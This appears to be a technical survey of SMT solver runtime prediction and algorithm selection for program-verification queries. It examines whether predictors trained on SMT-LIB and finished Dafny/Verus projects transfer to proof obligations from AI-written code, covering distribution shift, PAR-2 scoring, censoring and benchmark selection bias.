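# Solver runtime prediction for AI-written code: from benchmark formulas to machine-generated proof obligations

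## How verifiers create formulas and how solver time is predicted

Program verification means proving by machine that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translate the program and its specification into logical formulas. They pass the formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values make a formula over integers, arrays, bit-vectors and similar theories true. A proof obligation, or obligation for short, is a logical statement that must hold for the program to meet its specification. A query is the formula file sent to the solver, and it may contain one obligation or several.

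Some solver queries take milliseconds, and others run until they hit a time limit. *Algorithm Selection for SMT* (Scott, Niemetz and colleagues) notes that users often cannot tell in advance which features of a formula will make it easy. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate a solver's running time before it starts, or to choose the solver likely to finish first. The training data come from public formula collections and human-written verification projects. Language models now write programs too, and *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) already listed LLM-produced code among the things other groups had verified with the tool. No published study appears to have tested a benchmark-trained SMT runtime predictor on obligations from AI-written programs, so most of the evidence on whether the predictions hold for such code is indirect.

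### From program to query

In a verified program, the programmer writes a specification as well as executable code, usually a precondition and a postcondition for each function. The programmer also writes annotations: loop invariants, assertions, and calls to lemmas (separately proved facts). According to Dafny's documentation, the verifier must then prove each assertion where it appears, each invariant before the loop and after every iteration, each precondition at the call, and each postcondition at the return. Array indexing and division also create proof obligations.

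The documentation also lists what the verifier may assume, and many items appear on both lists. The verifier must prove an assertion where it appears and may then assume it in the code that follows. At a lemma call, the verifier must prove the lemma's precondition and may then assume its postcondition. An annotation therefore adds work for the solver and changes the facts it has for everything that follows.

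Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, a paper on a small solver for verification queries, work through a short Verus function. The function takes a vector `a` of integers and returns a number `ub`, and its postcondition is that no element of `a` exceeds `ub`. The code sets `ub` to 0, goes through the vector, and replaces `ub` with `a[i]` whenever `a[i]` is larger. (For a vector of negative numbers it returns 0, which is still an upper bound.) Verus cannot prove the postcondition from the code alone, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant:

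```
for all j:  0 ≤ j < i  →  a[j] ≤ ub
```

In words, at the start of the pass with index i, `ub` is at least as large as every element already visited. This creates three obligations:

- On entry to the loop the invariant must hold. Here i is 0, no j qualifies, and the statement is trivially true.
- Each pass must preserve the invariant: if it holds for i beforehand, it must hold for i + 1 afterwards.
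- On exit the invariant must imply the postcondition. By then i equals the length of the vector, so the invariant covers every element.

The Verus guide's page *Loops and invariants* explains that an invariant can be too weak to prove anything useful when the loop exits, or too strong to stay true after every iteration. Verus checks each loop separately from the function around it, which speeds up the solver but forces the author to repeat in the invariant any outside fact that the loop needs. Two authors can easily write different invariants for the same loop, and the solver then receives different formulas.

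Stripped down, the query for the preservation obligation has four parts:

```
0 ≤ i < len(a)
for all j:  0 ≤ j < i  →  a[j] ≤ ub
ub' = (if a[i] > ub then a[i] else ub)
not (for all j:  0 ≤ j < i + 1  →  a[j] ≤ ub')
```

The last line negates the goal. The solver searches for a vector, an index and a bound that satisfy all four lines at once. If none exist, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves by contradiction that the goal follows from the assumptions. A timeout or an answer of "unknown" does not show that the goal fails to follow from them. According to Verus' *SMT solving and automation*, true assertions can fail because no algorithm can prove every true formula of this kind, because a needed invariant or hint is missing, or because the solver reached its resource limit.

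The real query runs to about 6,000 lines. Nearly all of that is a prelude, a standard set of axioms for vectors and other built-in constructs that Verus includes with the query. If a runtime predictor counts symbols over the whole file, it mostly counts the prelude, so two quite different obligations from the same tool can produce similar counts. This is an inference that Shah and colleagues did not test.

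In this example, Verus sends each obligation as its own query. By default, Dafny combines all the assertions of a definition into one batch, which the user can split. Dafny's *How do {:split_here} and {:focus} work to divide up a proof?* warns that the prover may do better or worse on an assertion when another is in the same batch. A running time therefore applies to a whole query under particular tool settings and can't simply be divided among the obligations in it.

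### What the solver does with a query

If the negated goal in the example were true, some index j₀ between 0 and i would have a[j₀] > ub'. The solver splits this into two cases. If j₀ < i, it applies the invariant to j₀ and gets a[j₀] ≤ ub ≤ ub', a contradiction. Otherwise i ≤ j₀ < i + 1, and integer arithmetic forces j₀ = i. Equality reasoning then gives a[j₀] = a[i], which is at most ub' by the definition of ub', another contradiction.

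One component, a solver for plain true-or-false formulas, makes the case splits and proposes a truth value for every basic statement in the query. Other modules check the proposal against the rules of equality and arithmetic, and send back a new constraint whenever they find a conflict. The cycle repeats until a proposal passes every check or no proposal remains.

Applying the invariant to j₀ usually takes the most solver time, even though it looked like the easiest step. A "for all" statement over the integers stands for infinitely many statements, and the solver can use only a few of them. Most verifiers guide the choice with triggers, which are patterns attached to "for all" statements. When a term matching the pattern appears during the search, the solver substitutes the matching values and adds the result as a new fact. In the example, the trigger is a[j]. The term a[j₀] matches it,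 so the solver obtains the instance it needs.

Matching depends on an expression's form and largely ignores its meaning, as an example in Verus' *forall and triggers* shows. Suppose we know that `is_even(s[i])` holds for every element of a sequence `s`, and the trigger is the whole expression `is_even(s[i])`. Verus can prove `is_even(s[3])`, but it fails to prove the equivalent assertion `s[3] % 2 == 0` because nothing in the query has the form `is_even(s[…])`. Asserting `is_even(s[3])` one line earlier fixes the proof, as does loosening the trigger to `s[i]`.

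Dafny picks broad triggers by default, and Lattuada and colleagues write that in large systems projects, the many resulting instances can slow a solver until it times out. Verus picks as few triggers as it can and leaves more of the hinting to the programmer. In *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025) describe this kind of instantiation as the main source of long verification times, which can grow exponentially with the number of "for all" facts in scope. They count 49 such facts about sequences, maps, sets and multisets that Dafny's prelude contains and Verus' default context omits.

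The same paper introduces "broadcast" lemmas, a way to turn a lemma into one of these facts. An ordinary lemma call gives the solver the conclusion only for the values in the call. A broadcast lemma enters the query as a "for all" statement with its own trigger, and the solver can apply it wherever a term matches. For example, a lemma might state that a sequence still contains its old elements after someone appends a new one. Broadcasting this lemma saves the programmer from writing calls to it, but gives the solver more to search through.

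### Runtime predictors, selectors and portfolios

A runtime predictor is a learned function that maps numerical features of a query to an estimate of a solver's running time. Scott and colleagues write it as f_s: ℝⁿ → ℝ, where s is the solver and n is the number of features. Their features are all syntactic, such as how often each operator occurs and how deeply the "for all" and "there exists" statements nest. Fitting the function is ordinary regression on recorded running times. Many papers call such a predictor an "empirical hardness model", while *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) uses "empirical performance model".

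Solver time in seconds is noisy because it depends on the machine and on whatever else the machine is running. The solver Z3, which both Dafny and Verus use, also reports resource units, a count of its own work that stays the same across repeated runs of one build on one platform. In an example from Dafny's documentation, two batches took 0.134 and 0.136 seconds but used 63,182 and 169,237 resource units, a difference that a predictor trained on seconds would miss.

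Prediction is also harder when the data mixes queries with different outcomes. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a system for Boolean formulas, reports that predictions were more accurate with separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable inputs. In verification, a proved obligation is always an unsatisfiable query, while a draft with a wrong invariant or a missing hint tends to end in "unknown" or a timeout. Finished proofs and failed drafts are therefore probably different populations for a predictor, even when the same author wrote both.

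A portfolio is a set of solvers, or of settings for one solver, and a selector is a learned model that chooses one member of the portfolio for each query. The simplest selector predicts the runtime of every member and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. Another kind predicts which member of each pair will be faster, then picks the one that wins the most comparisons. Both depend only on the order of the predicted runtimes, so selection can work even when the estimates themselves are inaccurate. If every estimate is ten times too low, the choice of solver stays the same, but a time limit based on those estimates would cut off proofs that were about to succeed.

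According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), selecting an algorithm for each input is worthwhile when the algorithms in the portfolio do well on different inputs and quickly computed features can tell those inputs apart. For example, a selector could choose Dafny's arithmetic setting for each query. Z3 offers six arithmetic procedures. Dafny defaults to number 2 because it did best on the examples its developers had tried, but number 6 does better on non-linear arithmetic, such as multiplying two variables.

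### Scoring a selector

The usual score is PAR-2, an average running time in which each unsolved query counts as twice the time limit. For n queries and a time limit T,

```
PAR-2(s) = (1/n) · Σ t(s, q)

t(s, q) = running time of s on q,  if s solves q within T
          2T,                      otherwise
```

Two reference points go with it. The single best solver is the member of the portfolio with the best average. The virtual best solver is an imagined chooser that always picks the fastest member for each query and spends no time choosing. Gap closed is the share of the distance between them that a selector recovers:

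```
gap closed = (PAR-2(single best) − PAR-2(selector))
             / (PAR-2(single best) − PAR-2(virtual best))
```

Take three queries, two solvers and a limit of 60 seconds, so that an unsolved query costs 120.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | PAR-2 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A (single best) | 3 s | 9 s | unsolved | 44 | 0% |
| Solver B | 30 s | unsolved | 6 s | 52 | −21% |
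| Virtual best solver | 3 s | 9 s | 6 s | 6 | 100% |
| Selector choosing B, A, B | 30 s | 9 s | 6 s | 15 | 76% |
| Selector choosing A, B, A | 3 s | unsolved | unsolved | 81 | −97% |

The selector in the fourth row chooses the wrong solver for Query 1, but this loses little because both solvers finish. The selector in the last row makes two mistakes, each causing a timeout on a query that the other solver solves, and it does worse than always running solver A.

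Negative scores have no lower limit, and they can become extreme when the single best solver is already close to the virtual best, because the gap between the two is the denominator. Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022) give an extreme case in *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, using a penalty of ten times the time limit instead of two. The single best solver solved 99.65% of the instances that the virtual best solver did. A random-forest selector solved more than 90% of the instances and still scored about −19, or −1,900%. A large negative score can result from a bad selector or just a small denominator, and readers need the raw PAR-2 values to tell which.

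The single best solver also depends on which queries are used to choose it, and Amadini and colleagues found that definitions in the literature often don't specify them. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) uses the solver that did best on the training instances. Choosing on training rather than test queries usually makes little difference when the two sets are similar. When they aren't, the chosen solver may do poorly on the test queries, and a selector can look good merely by beating it.

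### The distribution behind the prediction

Lu, Sarnighausen-Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unified Graph and Language Representations for SMT Algorithm Selection*, give the standard statement of the selection problem. Let A be the portfolio, let u_α(x) be the performance of solver α on query x, and let D be a probability distribution over the queries of interest. The task is to find a selector f, a function from queries to members of A, that optimises the expected performance

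```
E[ u_f(x)(x) ],   with x drawn from D
```

With PAR-2 as the measure, the best f minimizes this expectation. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, because D is known only through samples. The developer trains f on one sample from D and tests it on a second, independent sample.

AI-written code matters for runtime prediction because it may affect D, the distribution of queries. A good test score is evidence about queries from the distribution that produced the test set. It supports predictions about other queries only to the extent that they resemble those. Lu and colleagues give an example of D: the formulas generated by one symbolic execution engine, a tool that explores a program's paths with symbols in place of concrete inputs. For verification queries, D depends on the verifier, its settings, and the habits of whoever wrote the programs and proofs.

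When a language model writes the code, it changes the branches, loops and operations that the verifier translates. Any annotations or lemmas it writes also change which obligations arise, which facts the solver may assume and which terms the triggers can match. If the verifier, its standard axioms and the solver stay the same, any difference between D and the new distribution must come from what the model writes and from the kinds of program people ask it to write.

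## What theory says about prediction under a changed mix of queries

Whether a predictor survives a change in D depends on what has changed. Write x for the features of a query and t for the time a solver takes on it. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

```
p(x, t) = p(x) · p(t | x)
```

The first factor is how often each set of feature values occurs. The second is how runtime depends on those values, which is what a runtime predictor learns.

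### Three kinds of shift

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) sets out a popular classification of such changes. Its definitions are for yes-or-no labels, but they carry over to solver outcomes and running times.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(t | x) stays the same. The upper-bound loop from the previous section needs only one invariant. If a language model writes six, five of them true but unnecessary, the query contains more "for all" facts and the solver slows down. If older queries with six such facts were just as slow, a predictor that counts them will raise its estimate by the right amount. But the training set may contain hardly any queries with six such facts, in which case the fitted function has to extrapolate to the new queries.

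Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in the share of each outcome: proved, false or timed out. Queries with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose a draft of the loop has an invariant with j ≤ i where it should have j < i. On entry i is 0, so the invariant requires a[0] ≤ 0, and plenty of vectors violate that. The obligation is false, and no amount of solver time will prove it. People make this mistake too, but an AI agent that submits twenty drafts before one verifies would send the solver far more failed obligations than an archive of finished proofs contains. (Where curators used Z3 to decide which queries to keep, the archive's shares partly reflect that choice as well.)

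An early selector for verification had this weakness. Healy, Monahan and Power (2017), in *Predicting SMT Solver Performance for Software Verification*, built it from 1,048 obligations in the example programs of Why3, a verification platform that can call many solvers. None of the eight solvers they used answered "Invalid" for any obligation. The paper calls this "a serious problem" because the selector could not recognise a false obligation in real use. Most conclusive answers came back very quickly, "Unknown" took slightly longer, and timeouts and failures took longest. A larger share of failed drafts would therefore raise the average time even if each kind of query took as long as before.

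A change in the mix of queries can also change average accuracy, even when the models stay the same. In *A Machine Learning Technique for Hardness Estimation of QFBV SMT Problems*, Abdul Aziz, Wassal and Darwish fitted separate models to satisfiable and unsatisfiable bit-vector queries. For the solver Boolector, the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the runtime was 0.149 on satisfiable queries and 0.308 on unsatisfiable ones. About 44% of their queries were satisfiable, which gives a pooled error of roughly 0.25. On a batch of finished proofs, where every query is unsatisfiable, the error would be 0.31.

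Concept shift is a change in the link itself, so that the same features now go with different runtimes. For this to happen, queries with equal features must be able to behave differently, and Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give a very small example with three true-or-false variables:

```
Formula 1:   x₁ = x₃,   x₁ ≠ x₂,   x₂ ≠ x₃     satisfiable
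Formula 2:   x₁ = x₃,   x₁ ≠ x₂,   x₂ = x₃     unsatisfiable
```

Each constraint becomes two "or" statements in the solver's input format. Every variable then occurs twice plain and twice negated in both formulas, so a model that only counts symbols must give both the same estimate. Graph neural networks learn from a formula's structure instead of from counts, but they have the same problem. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no test in the hierarchy theorists use to measure such networks can distinguish all larger pairs of this kind. In their experiments, industrial formulas also often needed more discriminating power than random ones.

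For a verification query, the hidden difference could be a trigger. Consider a lemma that enters the query as

```
for all x:   f(x) ≤ f(g(x))
```

With the trigger g(x), a term g(c) produces the single fact f(c) ≤ f(g(c)), and matching stops. With the trigger f(x), the term f(c) produces f(g(c)), which matches again and produces f(g(g(c))), continuing possibly until the time limit. The two versions differ by one letter, and the lightweight features that Lu and colleagues describe (counts of commands and built-in theory symbols, maximum term depth and file size) would be identical for both. If human authors mostly chose g(x) and a language model mostly chose f(x), the typical runtime at those feature values would be much higher for the model's queries.

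A fixed solver on a fixed machine takes roughly the same time on the same complete query text, whoever wrote it. So if the link between features and runtime changes, the features must leave out something that affects runtime and has become more or less common. Tasche proves a general version of this for classification. Dropping or merging features can turn covariate shift into a changed link, and the link is guaranteed to stay the same only if the reduced features keep everything in the full set that bears on the label. Label shift remains label shift when features are dropped or merged.

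Features can also include information that has no bearing on how an algorithm behaves. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, studied numerical optimisation algorithms that use only the order of the scores they observe. They stretched the scores of test problems unevenly while preserving their order, which changed the features but not the algorithms' behaviour. The predictor's R², the share of variance its estimates account for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching could not affect scored 0.45 both times, so it looked much worse than the first model on ordinary test data but did better on the stretched problems.

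SMT selectors use features that could fail in the same way, though this experiment did not involve SMT. For example, longer variable names increase file size without giving the solver more reasoning to do (though renaming can affect runtime through instability, discussed later). One of Lu and colleagues' selectors used only text descriptions of each benchmark, such as its application and origin. It closed 56% of the gap on quantifier-free bit-vector queries, compared with 48% for a selector trained on formula structure. Solvers don't read these descriptions, which help only because a benchmark's origin correlates with its structure in the library. That correlation may not hold for AI-written code from a new source.

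### A two-solver example

Suppose queries come in two types and the time limit is 60 seconds. Solver A takes 2 seconds on type 1 and times out on type 2, which counts as 120 seconds under PAR-2. Solver B takes 10 seconds on type 1 and 20 seconds on type 2. In the old mix 95% of queries are type 1, and in the new mix 60% are.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average, 95/5 mix | Average, 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
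| Solver A | 2 | 120 | 7.9 | 49.2 |
| Solver B | 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Selector with the type as a feature | 2 | 20 | 2.9 | 9.2 |

A selector whose features don't reveal a query's type has to treat all queries alike. Trained on the old mix, it always picks A, which is the right choice for that mix. On the new mix it still picks A and averages 49.2 per query, while always running B would average 14. The gap closed on the new mix is −733% if the single best solver is chosen on the new queries (B), and 0% if it is chosen on the training queries (A).

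The selector that has the type as a feature also gets slower, from 2.9 to 9.2, but only because the new queries are harder. It still makes the best choice every time. A new mix harms a selector when its features or its model fail to capture something that matters for the choice. In Tasche's terms, the link from type to faster solver stayed the same, but the link changed for a selector without the type, because the overall chance that A is the faster solver fell from 95% to 60%.

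Predictions can fail because of the model even if the features are adequate. When one solver is best for 95% of the training queries, a learning algorithm gains little accuracy by learning when to choose another. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) reports that, in numerical optimisation, selectors trained on a benchmark with one dominant algorithm mostly chose that algorithm, 90% of the time after training on one benchmark and 96% after training on another. In most cases, the selectors did not generalise across benchmarks.

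In this example, a rise of less than 2.5 percentage points in the share of type 2 queries is also enough to change the best fixed choice from A to B. If that share is s, A averages 2 + 118s and B averages 10 + 10s, and the two are equal at s ≈ 7.4%.

### How far the average cost can move

Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For an old distribution P and a new one Q over queries q,

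```
TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |Q(q) − P(q)|
```

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let c(q) be the PAR-2 cost of a fixed selector on query q, which lies between 0 and 2T for a time limit T. When the mix changes, the average cost changes by

```
Σ c(q) · (Q(q) − P(q))
```

The queries that became more common gained a total probability of TV, and the others lost the same amount. The sum is largest if every query that gained costs 2T and every query that lost costs 0. The reverse arrangement gives the largest fall. Hence

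```
| average cost under Q − average cost under P |  ≤  2T · TV(P, Q)
```

In the example, if queries of the same type are interchangeable, 35% of the probability moves from type 1 to type 2. The distance is 0.35, so the bound is 120 × 0.35 = 42. Solver A's runtime rose by 41.3, almost the full amount, because A is very fast on type 1 and times out on type 2. The same bound applies to solver B, whose runtime rose by 3.5, and to the selector with access to the type, whose runtime rose by 6.3.

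This bound is not much use at large distances. At a distance of 1 it allows a change of 120, which is the entire range of PAR-2. It is even weaker as a guarantee about which solver is better, because the difference between two solvers' PAR-2 scores can lie anywhere from −2T to 2T, so its average can change by as much as 4T · TV. A leads B by 2.6 on the old mix, and the bound guarantees that A stays ahead only up to a distance of about 0.011. A actually stays ahead up to 0.024.

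Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a related bound for classifiers and give two reasons for dissatisfaction with it. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance also takes in every difference between the distributions, including those that could never affect the classifier in question. They replace it with a narrower divergence, d, which counts only differences that matter to the class of classifiers under consideration. One can approximate divergences of this kind by training a model to tell old examples from new ones. The bound becomes

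```
new error  ≤  old error + ½ · d + λ
```

where λ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

Choosing between A and B is a classification problem of this sort if every wrong choice counts as one error, however much time it wastes. Without the type, the only classifiers are "always A" and "always B". "Always A" is wrong on 5% of old queries and 40% of new ones, so λ is 0.45. The divergence d is 0 because the available features look the same in both mixes. The bound is then 0.05 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.50, and the actual error is 0.40. A comparison of human-written and AI-written queries on those features would find no difference, even though the selector's error rate rises from 5% to 40%. Only λ reflects the change, and computing it requires knowing which solver is faster on the new queries.

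### Runtimes hidden by the time limit

A timeout shows only that the runtime exceeds the time limit T. Statisticians call such data right-censored. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) reports that timeouts make up more than 70% of the data points in some algorithm-selection collections. Recording each timeout as T makes the solver look faster than it is. Dropping timeouts removes the longest runs, which can make a model underestimate runtimes.

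Censoring matters more once conditions change. In the example, A's true time on type 2 could be 90 seconds or a week, and there is no way to tell which from the training data. Suppose the user doubles the limit to 120 seconds and keeps the old 95/5 mix. If A needs 90 seconds on type 2, it averages 6.4 seconds and beats B's 10.5. If A still times out, each failure counts as 240 seconds, so its average is 13.9 and B is the better choice.

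Healy and colleagues set a 10-second limit after running every solver for 60 seconds and finding that 99% of the useful answers arrived within 7.35 to 9.69 seconds, depending on the solver. This choice assumes, as they acknowledge, that the Why3 examples are a representative workload. If AI-written obligations take longer, a 10-second limit would leave more of their runtimes unmeasured.

Tornede and colleagues instead estimate the whole distribution of each solver's runtime, using methods from medical survival studies that can directly use runs known only to have lasted longer than T. The distribution also shows the risk of very long runs, which an average can hide. Suppose one solver takes 1 second nine times in ten and 100 seconds otherwise, and another always takes 12 seconds. The first has the lower mean, 10.9 seconds. But with a 60-second limit its PAR-2 score is 12.9, so the second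 solver, which scores 12, is the better choice.

### Wrong seconds, right ranking

A selector needs only the order of the predicted runtimes, so it can choose well even when the estimates are poor. In Healy and colleagues' results, for example, one model had an R² of −0.18, worse than predicting the average every time, and another had 0.28. When they called the solvers in each model's predicted order until one gave a conclusive answer, the first model's order took 14.92 seconds on average and the second's took 15.02. A random order took 19.06 seconds and a perfect one took 12.63.

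Some selectors deliberately discard the absolute scale. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains on each solver's cost relative to the other solvers on the same problem. Applied to running times, this would remove the effect of any slowdown that is proportional across all solvers. If every solver took three times as long on AI-written queries, such a selector could still choose well, at least until the slower runs began to hit the time limit. A shift that slows only one solver is more dangerous, and triggers could cause one because solvers handle "for all" statements differently.

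A pure ranking loses the information about how far apart the solvers are, so it treats all mistakes as equal, as Fehring, Hanselle and Tornede (2022) note in *HARRIS*. In the two-solver example, choosing wrongly wastes 8 seconds on type 1 and 100 on type 2. Lu and colleagues weight each training query by this difference, so that training emphasizes the choices where a mistake wastes the most time, but the weights come from the old queries. A test on AI-written code therefore has to measure both the error in predicted seconds and the accuracy of the ranking, since selection can succeed despite a large error and fail despite a mostly correct ranking.

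### What theory cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that an unchanged link and similar-looking features are not enough, for any learning method, unless the learner has some labelled examples from the new source. Its counterexample can be adapted to solver queries. Suppose every human-written query has an odd number of symbols and runs faster on A, while every AI-written query has an even number and runs faster on B, with the sizes interleaved over the same range. No size occurs in both groups, so no size has conflicting labels and the link counts as unchanged. A selector that learns a single size cutoff from the human-written queries will choose A almost everywhere and be wrong on almost all the AI-written ones. Reweighting the old queries to resemble the new ones, a remedy discussed again under retraining, cannot supply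 the missing labels.

The case is contrived, but real verification queries share the feature it depends on. The same formula seldom appears in both collections, so the data can hardly show that the link between formula and runtime has changed.

The size of the shift also can't be derived from theory. The 5% and 40% in the two-solver example are invented. The 7.4% tipping point can be calculated from the four running times, but the share of obligations from AI-written programs that would be type 2 cannot, and real queries may not divide into types like these at all. Finding out requires running the solvers on such obligations and recording the times.

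## What the benchmark collections contain and how they were filtered

The solver times used to train runtime predictors come from SMT-LIB, a public library of formulas from many tools and applications, and from smaller sets of queries from a few finished verification projects. Both were filtered before training, and some filters removed the kinds of query that a developer or an AI agent sends to a solver while a proof is unfinished.

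### The SMT-LIB library

In *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*, Schurr, Bobot and colleagues count 495,180 benchmark files in the 2025 release. Of these, 450,472 contain a single satisfiability check. The other 44,708 are incremental, meaning each holds a series of checks for the solver to answer in turn. The library contains 34.6 million checks, and a single file accounts for 2.6 million of them, or about 8%.

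The library sorts its files into folders by logic and then by family. A logic is a choice of theories and language features. QF_BV, for instance, covers bit-vector formulas with no "for all" or "there exists" statements. There are 287 families, each usually from one tool or application. Most formulas are "industrial", which is SMT-LIB's category for formulas generated by applications that rely on solvers, such as software verifiers. Other categories include "random" and "crafted". Crafted formulas test a particular algorithm or check that a solver follows the standard.

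Industrial formulas are easy to produce once the application exists, so Schurr and colleagues are not surprised that they dominate. This ease probably also explains why some families are so large. Most logics with at least five families have a few huge ones, and Schurr and colleagues warn that uniform sampling over-represents them. Formulas in a family share characteristics, so the ten-thousandth is likely to improve a predictor much less than the first hundred did.

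Lu and colleagues used 2,487 formulas from ABV (arrays and bit-vectors) and 1,537 from ALIA (arrays and linear integer arithmetic). All of the ABV formulas and the vast majority of the ALIA ones came from one program, Ultimate Automizer, running on tasks from a software verification competition. A good test score on ABV is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor would do on array and bit-vector formulas from other tools. Ultimate Automizer also finds its own invariants, so these formulas don't reflect how people or machines annotate code.

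Much of the SMT-LIB library looks very different from the queries that Verus and Dafny produce. Of the 54,905 formulas in the nine logics that Lu and colleagues studied, 79% belong to logics that exclude "for all" statements. One Verus query has 627 such statements, according to its SMT-LIB catalogue entry, and its file is 339 kilobytes, compared with an average of 4 kilobytes for ABV files. The nine logics did not include that query's logic, UFDTLIA, which combines uninterpreted functions, datatypes and linear integer arithmetic.

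Few formulas in the library remain unsolved. Schurr and colleagues suspect that contributors hesitate to submit difficult ones because they can't tell whether a formula is interesting or simply too large. If so, the library has few formulas with long runtimes even before any further selection.

### How the competition picks formulas

The solver times in the library's catalogue come from SMT-COMP, the annual solver competition. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, give the current selection rules. For the main track, the organisers discard every formula that all solvers solved in less than a second between 2018 and 2024. They then limit how many they take from a logic according to its size n:

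```
n ≤ 300             all of them
300 < n ≤ 600       300
600 < n ≤ 1000      n / 2
n > 1000            500 + (n − 1000) / 10
```

In logics with more than 600 formulas, the selection includes at least one formula from each new family, and the rest are drawn uniformly at random. Suppose a logic has 10,000 formulas and 9,000 of them belong to one old family. The competition takes 1,400, and about 1,260 of those (90%) come from that family. The cap shrinks the logic relative to other logics but leaves the family's share of it about the same. The organisers may also cut oversized families by hand, and they prefer formulas with a use outside SMT research.

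The competition also runs queries differently from a verifier. The catalogued Verus query originally ran with nine Z3 options, but these are now recorded only as text in its description because the rules allow just a few standard options in a benchmark file. A scrambler then makes small changes to each formula so that solvers cannot recognise it. In 2025, cvc5 proved this query in 7.8 seconds and another solver, iProver, in 7.4, while SMTInterpol had no answer after 20 minutes. The entry lists no time for Z3, so predicting Verus' running times requires separate measurements.

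Schurr (2026) writes in *Call for Benchmarks 2026* that the maintainers have been removing some commands from submitted files, such as requests for a satisfying assignment. These commands often affect solver performance, so the edited file may no longer match the contributor's use. Schurr asked the community whether the library should start accepting the commands.

### Whether the library already includes AI-written code

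The metadata for the Verus query gives the verifier, the project, the date and the person who generated the file, but has no field for who or what wrote the verified program. *SMT-LIB 2025 Release on Zenodo* (Preiner, 2025) lists 11,843 new single-check formulas, 1,255 of them in UFDTLIA. The contributors include the verification companies AdaCore and Certora, as well as Amar Shah, the lead author of *Sundance*. The announcement also has no information on who or what wrote the underlying code.

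The 2026 competition drew its formulas from the 2025 release, so nothing submitted in 2026 could appear in it. Winterer and colleagues adopted this rule to give entrants equal exposure to the formulas. Schurr set a submission deadline of 25 June for the 2026 release, but there seems to be no public announcement of its contents. Some formulas from AI-written code may have reached the library without a label, but there is no identifiable group of them on which to test a predictor.

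### Query sets from verified projects

For verification queries, researchers rely on much smaller collections. Shah and colleagues assembled four sets to compare their solver with others:

| Set | Queries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, development | 2,576 | Anvil, Atmosphere, SplinterDB, VeriSMo and other systems projects |
| Verus, held-out | 4,086 | CortenMM, OwlC, Verdict, vostd |
| Dafny | 11,674 | Komodo, two versions of VeriBetrKV |
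| F* | 3,195 | DICE*, vWasm |

The Dafny and F* queries come from Mariposa, an earlier suite for measuring instability that two of the *Sundance* authors helped build. F* is another programming language with a verifier that calls Z3. The first Verus set guided the development of Sundance, and part of it was included in the 2025 solver competition. The held-out set comes from newer projects that were not used in development.

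The 21,531 queries therefore come from perhaps one or two dozen pieces of software. The 11,674 Dafny queries come from just two systems, one of them in two versions. Nearly all the software is low-level systems and security code: kernels, storage systems, memory management, certificate checking and a secure boot process. A predictor trained on these sets therefore learns from very little ordinary application code. Shah and colleagues also removed queries with bit-vectors, non-linear arithmetic or strings, which Sundance does not support. This filter excluded 8.7% of the held-out Verus queries, 7.0% of the Dafny ones and 2.9% of the F* ones.

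The published version of the development set also contains duplicates. Shah and colleagues found that 1,187 of its 3,763 queries, almost a third, were extra copies of SplinterDB queries. The catalogued query above may be one of these copies, since it is in the Anvil folder but its file name begins with "splinterdb". If someone randomly assigns 75% of such data to training and 25% to testing, a test query with one copy has a three-in-four chance of having that copy in the training set, so the test score would partly measure memorization.

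### Selection by Z3

All these projects had passed verification with Z3 before anyone collected their queries, so Z3 solves the queries "by construction", as Shah and colleagues point out. When Z3 cannot prove a query, the developer adds an assertion, splits a lemma or changes a trigger, and tries again. Developers commit the code only when everything verifies, so the collection holds only the final version of each query.

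This can strongly distort a comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team's drafts produce 1,000 queries, all of them true. Z3 and cvc5 both solve 550 of them, each solves another 150 that the other cannot, and neither solves the remaining 150. If the team uses Z3, only the 700 queries that Z3 solved enter the collection unchanged. On those, Z3 scores 100% and cvc5 scores 79% (550 of 700), even though each solved 700 of the draft queries. The 150 queries that only cvc5 solved either disappear or return in a form that Z3 can solve. A selector trained on this collection therefore gets no examples of queries that cvc5 can solve and Z3 cannot.

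Shah and colleagues found that Z3 without proof output solved 99.8% of the held-out Verus queries within 60 seconds, leaving about 8 of 4,086 on which another solver could add a proof. On the Dafny queries Z3 solved 98.0%, leaving roughly 230. Apart from differences in speed, the gap between the single best and the virtual best solver must be small on such data. A gap-closed score is then unreliable because its denominator is close to zero.

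The verifiers are a second source of bias. Their developers have tuned the translation into formulas, the choice of triggers and the solver options to Z3's heuristics. This tuning can be specific to a single version of Z3. Shah and colleagues describe a Verus upgrade that replaced Z3 4.12.5 with version 4.16.0, after which some proofs failed in six dependent projects, as well as in Verus' own tests and standard library. Their experiments used Z3 5.3.0, which is newer than the versions the older projects used. This may be why it failed to solve a few queries that an earlier version had solved.

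Selection may not explain all of Z3's lead. Shah and colleagues also credit its mature heuristics for deciding when to apply "for all" statements, several of which Sundance lacks. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because that would require queries from projects developed against a different solver.

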